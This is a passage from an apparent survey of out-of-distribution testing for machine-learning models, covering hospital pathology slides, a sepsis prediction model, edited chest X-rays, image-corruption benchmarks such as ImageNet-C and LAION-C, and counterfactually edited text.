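Accuracy fell by 23 points between the familiar hospitals and the fifth one, but the two figures were measured on different slides. If the fifth hospital's tumours are harder to recognise, a model trained there would also do badly on them. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with another of their data sets, in which models find heads of wheat in pictures of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are hard to tell apart no matter where the training pictures were taken.

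They therefore argue for keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. Ideally, they would train one model on the usual hospitals and another on the fifth hospital, which supplies the test data, and then test both on the same slides. The fifth hospital's ten slides are too few for that, so the team moved one into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

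About 12 of the 23 points thus seem to come from unfamiliarity with the hospital, though the runs varied so much that this estimate could be off by seven or eight points. The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Koh and colleagues think their comparison understates what a model could achieve at that hospital, because one slide may not be enough to learn its staining. The hospital's slides may instead be more difficult. The 93.2% is also inflated, because those patches come from the same slides as the training patches and so share their stain, scanner and patient.

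Better training methods have since narrowed the gap. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a standard model that scored 95.2% at familiar hospitals and 78.3% at the new one. They also trained a generative classifier, which learns what tumour patches and normal patches each look like, then chooses the label that makes a new patch more probable. It scored 98.3% at familiar hospitals and 90.8% at the new one, though they describe the results on this data set as noisy.

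The main weakness is still the number of hospitals, since all 85,054 test patches come from ten slides at one hospital. If the patches were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points, but it would apply only to further patches from those slides. Accuracy at the fourth hospital was almost 15 points higher, partly because the team used that hospital to decide when to stop training. Adding a hospital requires another agreement over patient data and more outlines from experts, and methods that try to do without the labels have failed on some medical data.

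### A sepsis model already in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. An external validation tests a model on patients from outside the institutions that supplied its development data.

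Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan test used different labels as well as a different hospital. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted cases billed as sepsis and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after staff had already acted. Without a score from Epic's original hospitals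 under the same rules, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the new patients. A hospital deciding whether to switch on the alerts can still use the Michigan AUC of 0.63.

The choice of sepsis definition alone can substantially change a model's AUC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 hospital visits, so that its scores could not influence treatment. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions was used to label the visits.

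Conditions also change within a hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations of the sepsis model's first version.

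The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had done so. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. Local adjustment makes the hospital's patients part of the training distribution, so these figures do not measure how well the model would do at an unfamiliar hospital. Even after adjustment, the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. Only 13% to 26% of the patients above that score had sepsis. The labels count sepsis only in patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so an untreated case is recorded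 as no sepsis.

### Removing the disease and keeping the chest drain

External validation shows that a model does badly somewhere, but it seldom shows why. For example, a model meant to recognise a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) can score well by detecting the drain that doctors often insert to treat it. This shortcut matters most once treatment has worked, when the drain is still in place but the air has gone. In CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax. The test set has 16 of them, so accuracy measured on them can have a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points.

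Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, made more such images by removing the pneumothorax from X-rays that showed both. Their editor is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time, guided by a text description. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections. An edit then proceeds as follows:

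1. A person or an existing data set supplies two masks, which mark areas of the picture. The edit mask covers the pneumothorax and the keep mask covers the drain.
2. The program adds noise to the X-ray until almost nothing of it is left, and records what the model would need to retrace its steps to the original.
3. The model removes the noise again, this time with the description "No acute cardiopulmonary process". At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with the description (ε₁) and once without it (ε₀). Inside the edit mask, the program uses ε₀ + 15(ε₁ − ε₀), which greatly strengthens the effect of the description. Elsewhere it uses ε₀.
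4. After each step, the program restores the area under the keep mask from the original. The rest of the picture may change slightly, which avoids a visible seam around the edit.
5. A separate model represents pictures and reports as lists of numbers. It compares the change in the picture, ΔI, with the intended change in the report, ΔT, by calculating (ΔI · ΔT)/(‖ΔI‖‖ΔT‖). This is 1 if both changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The program discards edits that score below 0.2.

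The procedure left 628 images with a drain and no pneumothorax. Pérez-García and colleagues made a similar test for COVID-19, using a model trained on positive scans from one source and negative scans from another. Such a model can learn to recognise the source, for example from the markers technicians place on the film. The team created 2,774 images by removing the signs of COVID-19 from scans from the first source without changing anything outside the diseased areas.

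| Task | Training data | Accuracy on real test scans (%) | Accuracy on edited scans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from the same source | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax | CANDID-PTX | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax | Another collection, with drains and pneumothoraces outlined | 93.7 | 81.7 |

A model that scores 5.5% on the edited scans still diagnoses COVID-19 in nearly all of them. This could mean that it relies on the scan's source, or that the editor failed to remove the disease. The model trained on a single source helps to decide between these explanations. If the editor had left clear signs of COVID-19, that model should have done badly too, but it did about as well as on real scans. In the pneumothorax test, the model trained on better data lost 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues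 conclude that it still relies on drains a little, but traces of pneumothorax left by the editor would also lower its score.

The two accuracy columns are not strictly comparable, because the edited sets contain only scans without the disease. A model that never diagnosed the disease would get 100% on them.

### How edits go wrong

The editor is trained on the same kind of hospital data as the models it tests, so it can learn the same spurious correlations. When Pérez-García and colleagues tried LANCE, an earlier method that relies only on the text description, removing the pneumothorax also removed the drain. Another method, DiffEdit, generates its own edit mask, which often included the drain. RadEdit avoids this because it requires masks as input, but supplying them takes some of the expert labour that editing was meant to save. Masks also work only if the disease and the feature to keep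 are mostly in separate parts of the image.

In *Beyond Target Scores*, Zhou (2026) measured the unintended changes that image-editing models make. The models had to add more and more fluid around the lungs in a chest X-ray, while a separate classifier scored the image from 0 to 1 for each of 14 other findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. With an ordinary diffusion editor, the median change in these scores was 0.46. Findings that often accompany fluid in real patients tended to change the most. When Zhou penalised such changes during editing, the median fell to 0.20, and the fluid still increased almost as steadily.

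That improvement is partly to be expected, since the same classifier was used to guide the editor and to score its output. RadEdit's filter also shares its text-reading component with the editor, so an error in how that component represents a medical term could affect both. Human readers provide a more independent check. In Zhou's study, two radiology trainees ranked edited pictures by severity without knowing how they had been made. Their ranking agreed better with the intended one for the penalised editor (a rank correlation of 0.61) than for the ordinary one (0.47). But two trainees are a small sample, and agreement about the fluid does not show that the rest of the picture stayed the same.

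Newer scan-editing models have yet to be shown to work on data from other hospitals. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), 93.5% of 2,400 edits met the combined criteria for a valid edit, but all the scans came from one source collection.

### Checking simulated scanners against real ones

The most convincing way to check edited scans is to see whether a model's results on them predict its results on real scans. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this for changes of scanner in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. A scanner affects the whole image, so masks don't help. Their generator compresses each image into a code meant to capture the patient's anatomy and records the make of scanner separately. To edit a scan, it keeps the code, changes the recorded make and rebuilds the image.

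The team trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner and tested them on scans edited to look as if they came from another. They then tested the same classifiers on real scans from the other make, matched for age group and pneumonia rate. A similar experiment used mammograms, with breast density as the label. For comparison, the team applied simple distortions, such as blur or extra brightness, to the original scans. The table gives each method's average error in predicting the real change in performance, measured by average precision for X-rays and AUC for mammograms.

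| New scanner | Error with edited scans | Error with the best simple distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Philips (X-ray) | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| IDC (X-ray) | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Senograph 2000D (mammogram) | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia (mammogram) | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Clearview CSm (mammogram) | 0.003 | 0.013 |

Editing was much more accurate than the best distortion for two of the five scanners. This comparison slightly favors the distortions, because nobody would know in advance which one would be best. Edited scans also correctly predicted that performance would improve on the IDC scanner, which the distortions did not. For the Senograph 2000D, however, edited scans underestimated a substantial drop and were barely more accurate than a change of brightness.

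For X-ray scanners, the correlation between predicted and real changes in performance was 0.93. This figure overstates the accuracy of the predictions, because performance rose on one scanner and fell on the other, and a method that only told the two cases apart would also get a high correlation. The rank correlation was 0.49, so predictions from edited scans put about three in four pairs of results in the right order.

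The generator was also trained on images from the new scanners, though without diagnoses. It can therefore help a hospital that has many scans from a new machine but few labels for them. It cannot show what a scanner's images will look like before anyone has collected some.

### What each kind of test establishes

An edited scan can be compared with the in-distribution original, which shows the same patient without the change. If the model's answer changes, the edit is the cause, and the only uncertainty is whether the editor changed more than it should have. A test at another hospital cannot separate the effects of stain, scanner and patients as easily, but it includes all of them, along with differences that nobody thought of. Editing can only test for a feature, such as a chest drain, if someone already suspects that it affects the model's answer.

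Passing tests on scans with one edit each is therefore weak evidence that a model is ready for a new hospital. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models and found that several shifts together usually reduced performance more than one alone.

Edited scans also don't show how often the problem will arise on a given ward, which has to be found from the ward's own records. The pneumothorax model trained on CANDID-PTX was right on 17.9% of scans with a drain and no pneumothorax. Such scans make up about 1% of that collection, so the model's overall accuracy of 93.3% implies about 94% on the rest. On a ward where they make up 20% of scans, the expected accuracy would be 0.2 × 17.9% + 0.8 × 94% ≈ 79%, if the edited scans are as difficult as real ones and nothing else differs.

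## Image distortions after models have been trained on the web

Editing a chest X-ray takes a generative model and expert masks, but a short program can make some edits to ordinary photographs. Blurring a picture of a dog or adding fog to it produces a counterfactual example whose correct label is still "dog". However, cameras and websites also produce blurred and foggy pictures. A model trained on the web has probably seen many of them, so they may no longer be out-of-distribution for it.

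### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known test of this kind. Unlike ImageNetV2, which was meant to keep ImageNet's distribution the same, this test was designed to change it. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 distortions, each at five intensities, to ImageNet's validation images. They chose distortions that are common in real photographs, including noise from poor light, blur from a moving camera, snow, fog, pixelation and heavy JPEG compression.

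Some distortions do more damage than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an early neural network. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on distortion c at intensity s, its corruption error for that distortion is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

The final score is the average over the 15 distortions, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a stronger network than AlexNet, scored 76.7%. On undistorted images its error rate was 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Its relative advantage over AlexNet was therefore much smaller on distorted images than on clean ones.

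The test was meant to measure how models handle distortions that are new to them, so Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on its 15 distortions, and to say so clearly if they did. They cited earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a model for other types. A model trained on the test's own distortions could thus score well and still fail on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can follow this rule when they create the distorted training pictures themselves, but it does not help when such pictures are included unnoticed among millions of others.

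### Familiar images and familiar types of image

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million pictures and captions from the web, similar to the data CLIP was trained on. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar distortions. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model performs well on unfamiliar distortions, or only that its training data included similar ones.

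*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. In sample contamination, the training data contain the test images or near-duplicates of them. In domain contamination, the training data contain other images of the same type, such as sketches of different objects when the test consists of pencil sketches.

An earlier study removed near-duplicates of several test sets from a LAION collection and found that CLIP models trained on the rest still did well on those tests, which suggested that contamination did not explain their performance. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures. Several of the tests consisted of renditions, so the models had still been trained on millions of pictures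 of the same kind.

### Retraining CLIP without drawings

To measure the effect of those pictures, the team needed a large training set without any renditions. They started with 200 million deduplicated LAION pictures and labelled 19,000 by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A natural image was a photograph, or looked like one, with fine textures intact. They used 13,000 of the labels to train classifiers to sort the whole collection, and kept the rest to check the results.

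The classifiers had to be strict, because even a small share of overlooked drawings would amount to millions. The team set the thresholds so that 98% of the pictures accepted as natural in a validation set were natural, and did the same for renditions. They discarded most of the collection as uncertain, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the collection, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The team also cleaned the test sets, because several that were meant to contain drawings also contained photographs.

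They then trained new CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures and tested them on the cleaned test sets.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. The model in the middle row did just as well as the one trained on the random sample, although its training set contained no pictures classed as ambiguous. The many ambiguous pictures in the random sample therefore can't be the main reason for the better results on drawings. The size of the training set also made little difference. With 4 million to 57 million pictures, models trained only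 on natural images consistently reached about 40% of the usual accuracy on most of the rendition tests.

This comparison is strong evidence because only the training data changed, as Koh and colleagues recommended for WILDS, so the difficulty of the drawings cannot explain the gap. The 17.8% result is still far better than guessing, so CLIP does transfer some of what it learns from photographs to drawings, though it may transfer slightly less than that figure suggests. On a second set of hand-labelled pictures, only 95% of those accepted as natural were natural, so the "natural" training set could contain up to three million other pictures, some of them drawings.

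The method requires access to the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model. Training each of these fairly small models took several days on four or eight high-end processors. The method also requires a type of image that a classifier can recognise reliably, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect some types to be harder to define than drawings. Slight blur is probably one of them, since most photographs are slightly blurred.

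### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues left the training data alone and looked for distortions that the web was unlikely to contain. Their test set, LAION-C, starts from 4,368 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, with 273 in each of 16 broad classes such as "dog", "boat" and "tool". The classes are broad so that people can take the test too. The team removed photographs that showed objects from more than one class, then applied six distortions:

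- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the picture with a different photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** pastes 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs onto it.
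- **Luminance Checkerboard** divides it into a grid and changes the brightness of the squares in a checkerboard pattern.

Each distortion comes in five intensities, for a total of 131,040 images. The team tested 58 vision models on these images and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of 48,000.

### Are the distortions really new?

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further than ImageNet-C from what these models were trained on. One is that their search of LAION found pictures like those in ImageNet-C, but this does not show that LAION lacks pictures like those in LAION-C. Photographic mosaics are a familiar art form, and a publicly available program inspired the code for the Glitched distortion, so the web probably contains some examples of both. A classifier trained to find such pictures, like the one for drawings, could estimate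 how many there are.

Li and colleagues also argue that LAION-C is probably further from the training data than ImageNet-C because it is harder for models that nearly solve ImageNet-C. Even on the same 16 classes, the better models had similar, high scores on ImageNet-C but widely different scores on LAION-C. But a picture can also be hard because little of the object is visible, and at the highest intensity, Stickers hides about 92% of the object. The team also set the intensities so that either people or a mid-sized model would do no better than guessing at the highest level. LAION-C would therefore have been difficult even if its distortions had been common in the training data.

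The last argument uses a measure of the distance between two collections of images, the Fréchet inception distance. A neural network, in this case one trained as part of CLIP, turns each picture into a list of numbers. The measure then compares the average list (μ) in each collection, and how the numbers vary together (the covariance matrix Σ):

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if both collections have the same average and covariance. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

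This distance is better evidence than difficulty, because it doesn't depend on whether models give the right answers. However, it compares whole collections, so rare images barely affect it. If one picture in 10,000 were a mosaic, LAION-400M would contain 40,000 mosaics, which might be enough for a model to learn from but would hardly change the average. The distance therefore shows that LAION-C's images differ from a typical LAION picture, but LAION could still contain some like them.

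### Can anyone solve them?

If a distortion destroys all trace of the object, no model could recognise it, so a low score is not evidence of a weakness in the model. To check whether the objects were still recognisable, Li and colleagues took a large model trained on two billion LAION pictures and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on over 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. They also tested 19 students in a darkened room. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each made 600 judgements, for a total of 11,400.

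The table shows accuracy averaged over the five intensities. The "best model" for each distortion is the one that scored highest on it without fine-tuning, among the 18 models whose results the paper lists in full.

| Distortion | Large model before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
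| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on every distortion, so most of the images contain enough information to identify the object. The exceptions are at the highest intensities, such as the strongest version of Stickers, where the fine-tuned model was right only 14.3% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. (The paper reports 67.4% accuracy on Stickers overall after fine-tuning, but its figures for the five intensities average 61%.) Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model succeeded partly by using features that people would ignore.

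The fine-tuning results are also better evidence of novelty than the original difficulty argument. As in the CLIP experiment, the test images stayed the same and only the training changed. Fine-tuning added 42 points on Vertical Lines, so the model had not learned to handle that distortion before. It added less than 10 points on Luminance Checkerboard, which seems to have been fairly easy from the start. Getting used to the 16 classes explains little of the improvement, since the model already classified 99.8% of undistorted images correctly.

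### Models compared with people

A few years earlier, people had been far better than models at recognising distorted pictures. On LAION-C, the best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and were far ahead on the other three. The strongest model, an image classifier called EVA-G, averaged 67.5% accuracy. Averaging the best person's score on each distortion gives 55.2%, and the average for all participants was 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%.

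Small differences in these results mean little. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so about six people judged each distortion, and a single person's score on 300 pictures has a margin of error of five or six points. Chance could therefore explain the best person's lead of about four points on Mosaic, but not the models' lead of 41 points on Geometric Shapes.

When a distortion hides the object, models may succeed by recognising its surroundings. Li and colleagues think models probably use the background pixels visible between the stickers. A few patches of water, for instance, would make "boat" a good guess. LAION-C leaves the original backgrounds in place, so models can use this shortcut just as they can on the original ImageNet. The photographs have also been public since 2012, and a model may have been trained on the undistorted originals.

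Models and people also made mistakes on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of pictures on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The values lay between about 0.15 and 0.45. If both are right half the time, for example, chance alone gives 50% agreement, and a κ of 0.3 means that they agree on 65% of pictures. A model with a person's overall score may thus fail on pictures that the person finds easy.

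### The price of novelty

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose distortions that cameras often produce, while Li and colleagues chose ones that hardly ever occur, such as showing a scene through 1,200 fragments of other photographs. Li and colleagues present LAION-C as a stand-in for unexpected problems that a model may encounter in use. That is plausible, but they did not test whether scores on LAION-C predict performance on real pictures with unexpected problems. Stammel and colleagues did make this kind of comparison, between simulated and real scanners.

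The two tests partly agree. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the tests was 0.66, so they ranked about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. They disagree on the other 17%, and someone choosing between the two models in such a pair has no evidence about which test to trust.

If the model's task is to recognise objects in fog, ImageNet-C's fog is still the more useful test. Training on foggy pictures helps with that task, and the score should reflect it. Domain contamination undermines only the conclusion that the model would do equally well under conditions absent from its training data. Sample contamination is worse, because a model that has memorised the test pictures may fail on other pictures with the same kind of fog.

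LAION-C will probably become less novel too. Its images and code are public, and a web crawl could collect them even though Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on them.

### Methods designed around a test

A test can also lose its value if researchers know how it was built, even if none of its items enter the training data. The clearest case is VQA-CP, a benchmark that makes common training answers rare in the test set. It does this separately for each of 65 question types, identified by their opening words.

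*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* shows how much a program can gain from knowing that common training answers are rare in the test set, even if it ignores the picture. The program identifies the question type and picks an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to the answer's frequency in the training set. Suppose 90% of the training answers for some type are "yes" and 10% are "no". The program then answers "no" with probability (1/0.1)/(1/0.1 + 1/0.9) = 90%. If the test set has the opposite mix, the program is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

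On the real test set, the random program scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, while the best published methods in the comparison reached 72.8% and 31.1%. On questions held back from the training set, which had the familiar mix of answers, the program's scores fell to 55.4% and 11.1%.

Researchers usually missed such losses because they measured performance on familiar data with a retrained copy of their method. They trained and tested this copy on VQA v2, an older version of the data set in which "yes" and "no" are about equally common. Reversing the frequencies changes little when they are nearly equal, so the test did not reveal the loss. The study recommends testing the same trained model on both familiar and out-of-distribution data, and concentrating on questions with many possible answers, on which the random program scored 0.02%.

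ImageNet-C's rules ban training on its 15 distortions but allow others, such as a different kind of random noise, so researchers can still prepare their models for the test by training on similar distortions. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that some training methods improved ImageNet-C scores only because their artificial distortions resembled those in the test.

### When the training data are secret

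Researchers could search LAION when building LAION-C, but the developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that a test can still be shown to be out-of-distribution for such models.

Lin and colleagues used ordinary photographs of everyday scenes and streets in which people had already labelled the objects. They used two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name fit the picture, and flagged an object if its name scored below 0.05 or if the name of something else scored higher. The flagged objects were mostly common things, such as cars, that were incidental to the scene or looked unusual. Objects flagged using both models supplied about 18,000 difficult yes/no questions, such as whether the image contains a car. GPT-4o correctly answered 92.0% of questions about unflagged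 objects and 65.1% of the difficult ones. Gemini's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 63.5%.

To argue that these objects are out-of-distribution, Lin and colleagues started with 50 open models whose training data are known. All had trained on COCO, a public collection that also supplied some of the test photographs. Lin and colleagues flagged objects in COCO's training photographs by the same rule, then checked whether the text each model had learned from mentioned those objects. For 49 of the 50 models, they could be 95% confident that the text mentioned no more than 5% of the flagged objects. For 27 models, they could be equally confident that it mentioned no more than 2%. The flagged training and test items were alike in a statistical comparison, so Lin and colleagues extended the conclusion to the test set. They also showed that accuracy fell by similar amounts for GPT-4o, Gemini and two open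 models, and inferred that the questions are out-of-distribution for GPT-4o and Gemini as well.

The check on the open models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the photographs it used were in the models' training data and only a mention of the object was missing. Even if the training text never mentioned the car at the edge of one photograph, the training data still included many other photographs of cars. The 50 models also include several sizes of the same model, which probably share much of their training data, so they are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

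The inference about models whose training data is secret is weaker still. Lin and colleagues selected objects that two models matched poorly with their names, and other models may do poorly on them for the same reasons, such as small size or poor visibility. The definition of "similar" was also generous. GPT-4o's drop in accuracy differed from the open models' average by about five points but still counted as equivalent because the two open models differed so much from each other.

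Lin and colleagues address the objection that their questions are just hard. They used an object detector to find 2,641 objects that it identified with low confidence. Only 206 of the 5,079 difficult COCO items in OODBench, about 4%, were among them. Across nine models, accuracy fell by 6 to 33 points on the detector's hard objects and by 12 to 28 points on OODBench's. OODBench therefore contains a different kind of difficulty that affects models more evenly. But a detector and a model that matches text to pictures may fail on different objects even when both have been trained on plenty of similar examples. A better test would be to retrain an open model with captions that mention the objects flagged for OODBench. If its accuracy on OODBench then rose sharply, as CLIP's did on drawings once its training data included them, the likely cause of the difficulty would be too few similar training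 examples.

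## Edited sentences and altered reasoning problems

Edited text is hard to label correctly because changing one word may change the right answer, leave it the same or make it unclear. Blurring a photograph of a dog, by contrast, does not change its label. A program can compute the new label for an altered arithmetic problem, but that problem may be harder than the original.

### Film reviews rewritten by hand

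Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One original review calls a scene one of the "worst" in any sports film and gives the film 3 stars out of 10. The edited version calls the scene one of the "wildest" and gives the film 8. Both versions are about a sports film, so a model that has learned to associate sports films with bad reviews will get one of them wrong.

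The workers spent about five minutes on each review, so the 2,440 edited reviews took roughly 200 hours. A then-common type of neural network, trained on the original reviews, correctly classified 79.3% of the original test reviews and 55.7% of the edited ones, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Models trained only on edited reviews also did worse on the originals, so the edits had patterns of their own.

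In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) had researchers who knew a data set well, often because they had created it, make small changes to its test items, usually to change the right answer. An original item and its variants form a contrast set. The team made contrast sets for ten data sets, including NLVR2, in which the model has to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. A leading model scored 76.4% on the original NLVR2 items and 61.1% on the variants, but it got every item right in only 30.1% of the contrast sets.

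Experts looking for a model's weaknesses might write items that are harder for people too, so the team also tested people on some of the data sets. The edited film reviews were hardly any harder for people, who scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the variants, while BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a passage refers to, people lost almost 7 points and the model lost 15, so greater difficulty may explain part of the model's loss.

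### Edits written by language models

A language model can write an edit in seconds. Researchers usually check whether the label has changed, whether the text is still close to the original, and whether it reads naturally. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, applied these checks to edits that three open models had written in six languages. They measured closeness by comparing numerical representations of the two texts, and naturalness by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each successive word.

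To test whether an edit changed the label, they checked whether it changed a separate classifier's prediction. In English, the prediction changed for 87% to 92% of the edits meant to change a sentence's topic, but for only 43% to 51% of those meant to change the logical relation between two sentences. The topic edits often changed the prediction without changing the sentence's actual topic. Some edits left the original text unchanged, including 6.7% of the topic edits. Others inserted a "not" that didn't change the label, contradicted themselves or were in the wrong language.

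The examples in the models' instructions show how hard the task is. In one, "The athlete set a new record in the marathon" becomes "The patient showed improvement in the rehabilitation". The topic changes from sports to health, but so does almost every content word. The other example pairs "A woman is talking to a man" with a sentence about a brown-haired woman and a man with a backpack. According to the instructions, the second sentence follows from the first, and replacing "man" with "student" makes the relation neutral. But the first sentence mentions neither brown hair nor a backpack, so the relation was already neutral.

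Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, asked 90 people to label edits written by five models, each using two methods. People judged 45 edits from each combination of model and method on each task. For short film reviews, the share of edits that changed the label ranged from 42% to 73% and averaged 58%. Even the best automatic judge differed from people by about 23 points on average. In one case, Llama 3 70B rated about 86% of its own film-review edits as successful, while people rated 42% as successful. With only 45 edits, the human figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, far too small to explain the difference.

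Filtering out bad edits helps, but it also removes many good ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language models as judges on restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited and other workers had labelled. The sample of 529 edits deliberately included many failures, which left 83% of the edits correct. The judges rejected 84% of the failed edits and half of the correct ones, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct. Getting 1,000 accepted items would take about 2,300 edits like these, and the accepted ones might be the most obvious, which would make the test easier.

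Asking for smaller edits makes failure more likely. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to edit short descriptions of people, houses and patients so that the model's own prediction would change. When the task was to predict income from age and education, the edits succeeded 97% of the time on average, but this fell to 36% when the models had to make the smallest edit that would work. Without that instruction, they often changed far more than necessary. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house allowed in 46% of cases. The study concerns the models' own predictions, but the same trade-off affects test items, because a small edit may not change the right answer and a large one makes it unclear which change mattered.

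Some researchers pair existing records instead of writing edits. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of records, such as those of two patients, that differ in at most two recorded features. These pairs are realistic, and many already have recorded outcomes. However, the two patients also differ in many unrecorded features, which may explain a difference in their outcomes.

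### Templates that compute their own answers

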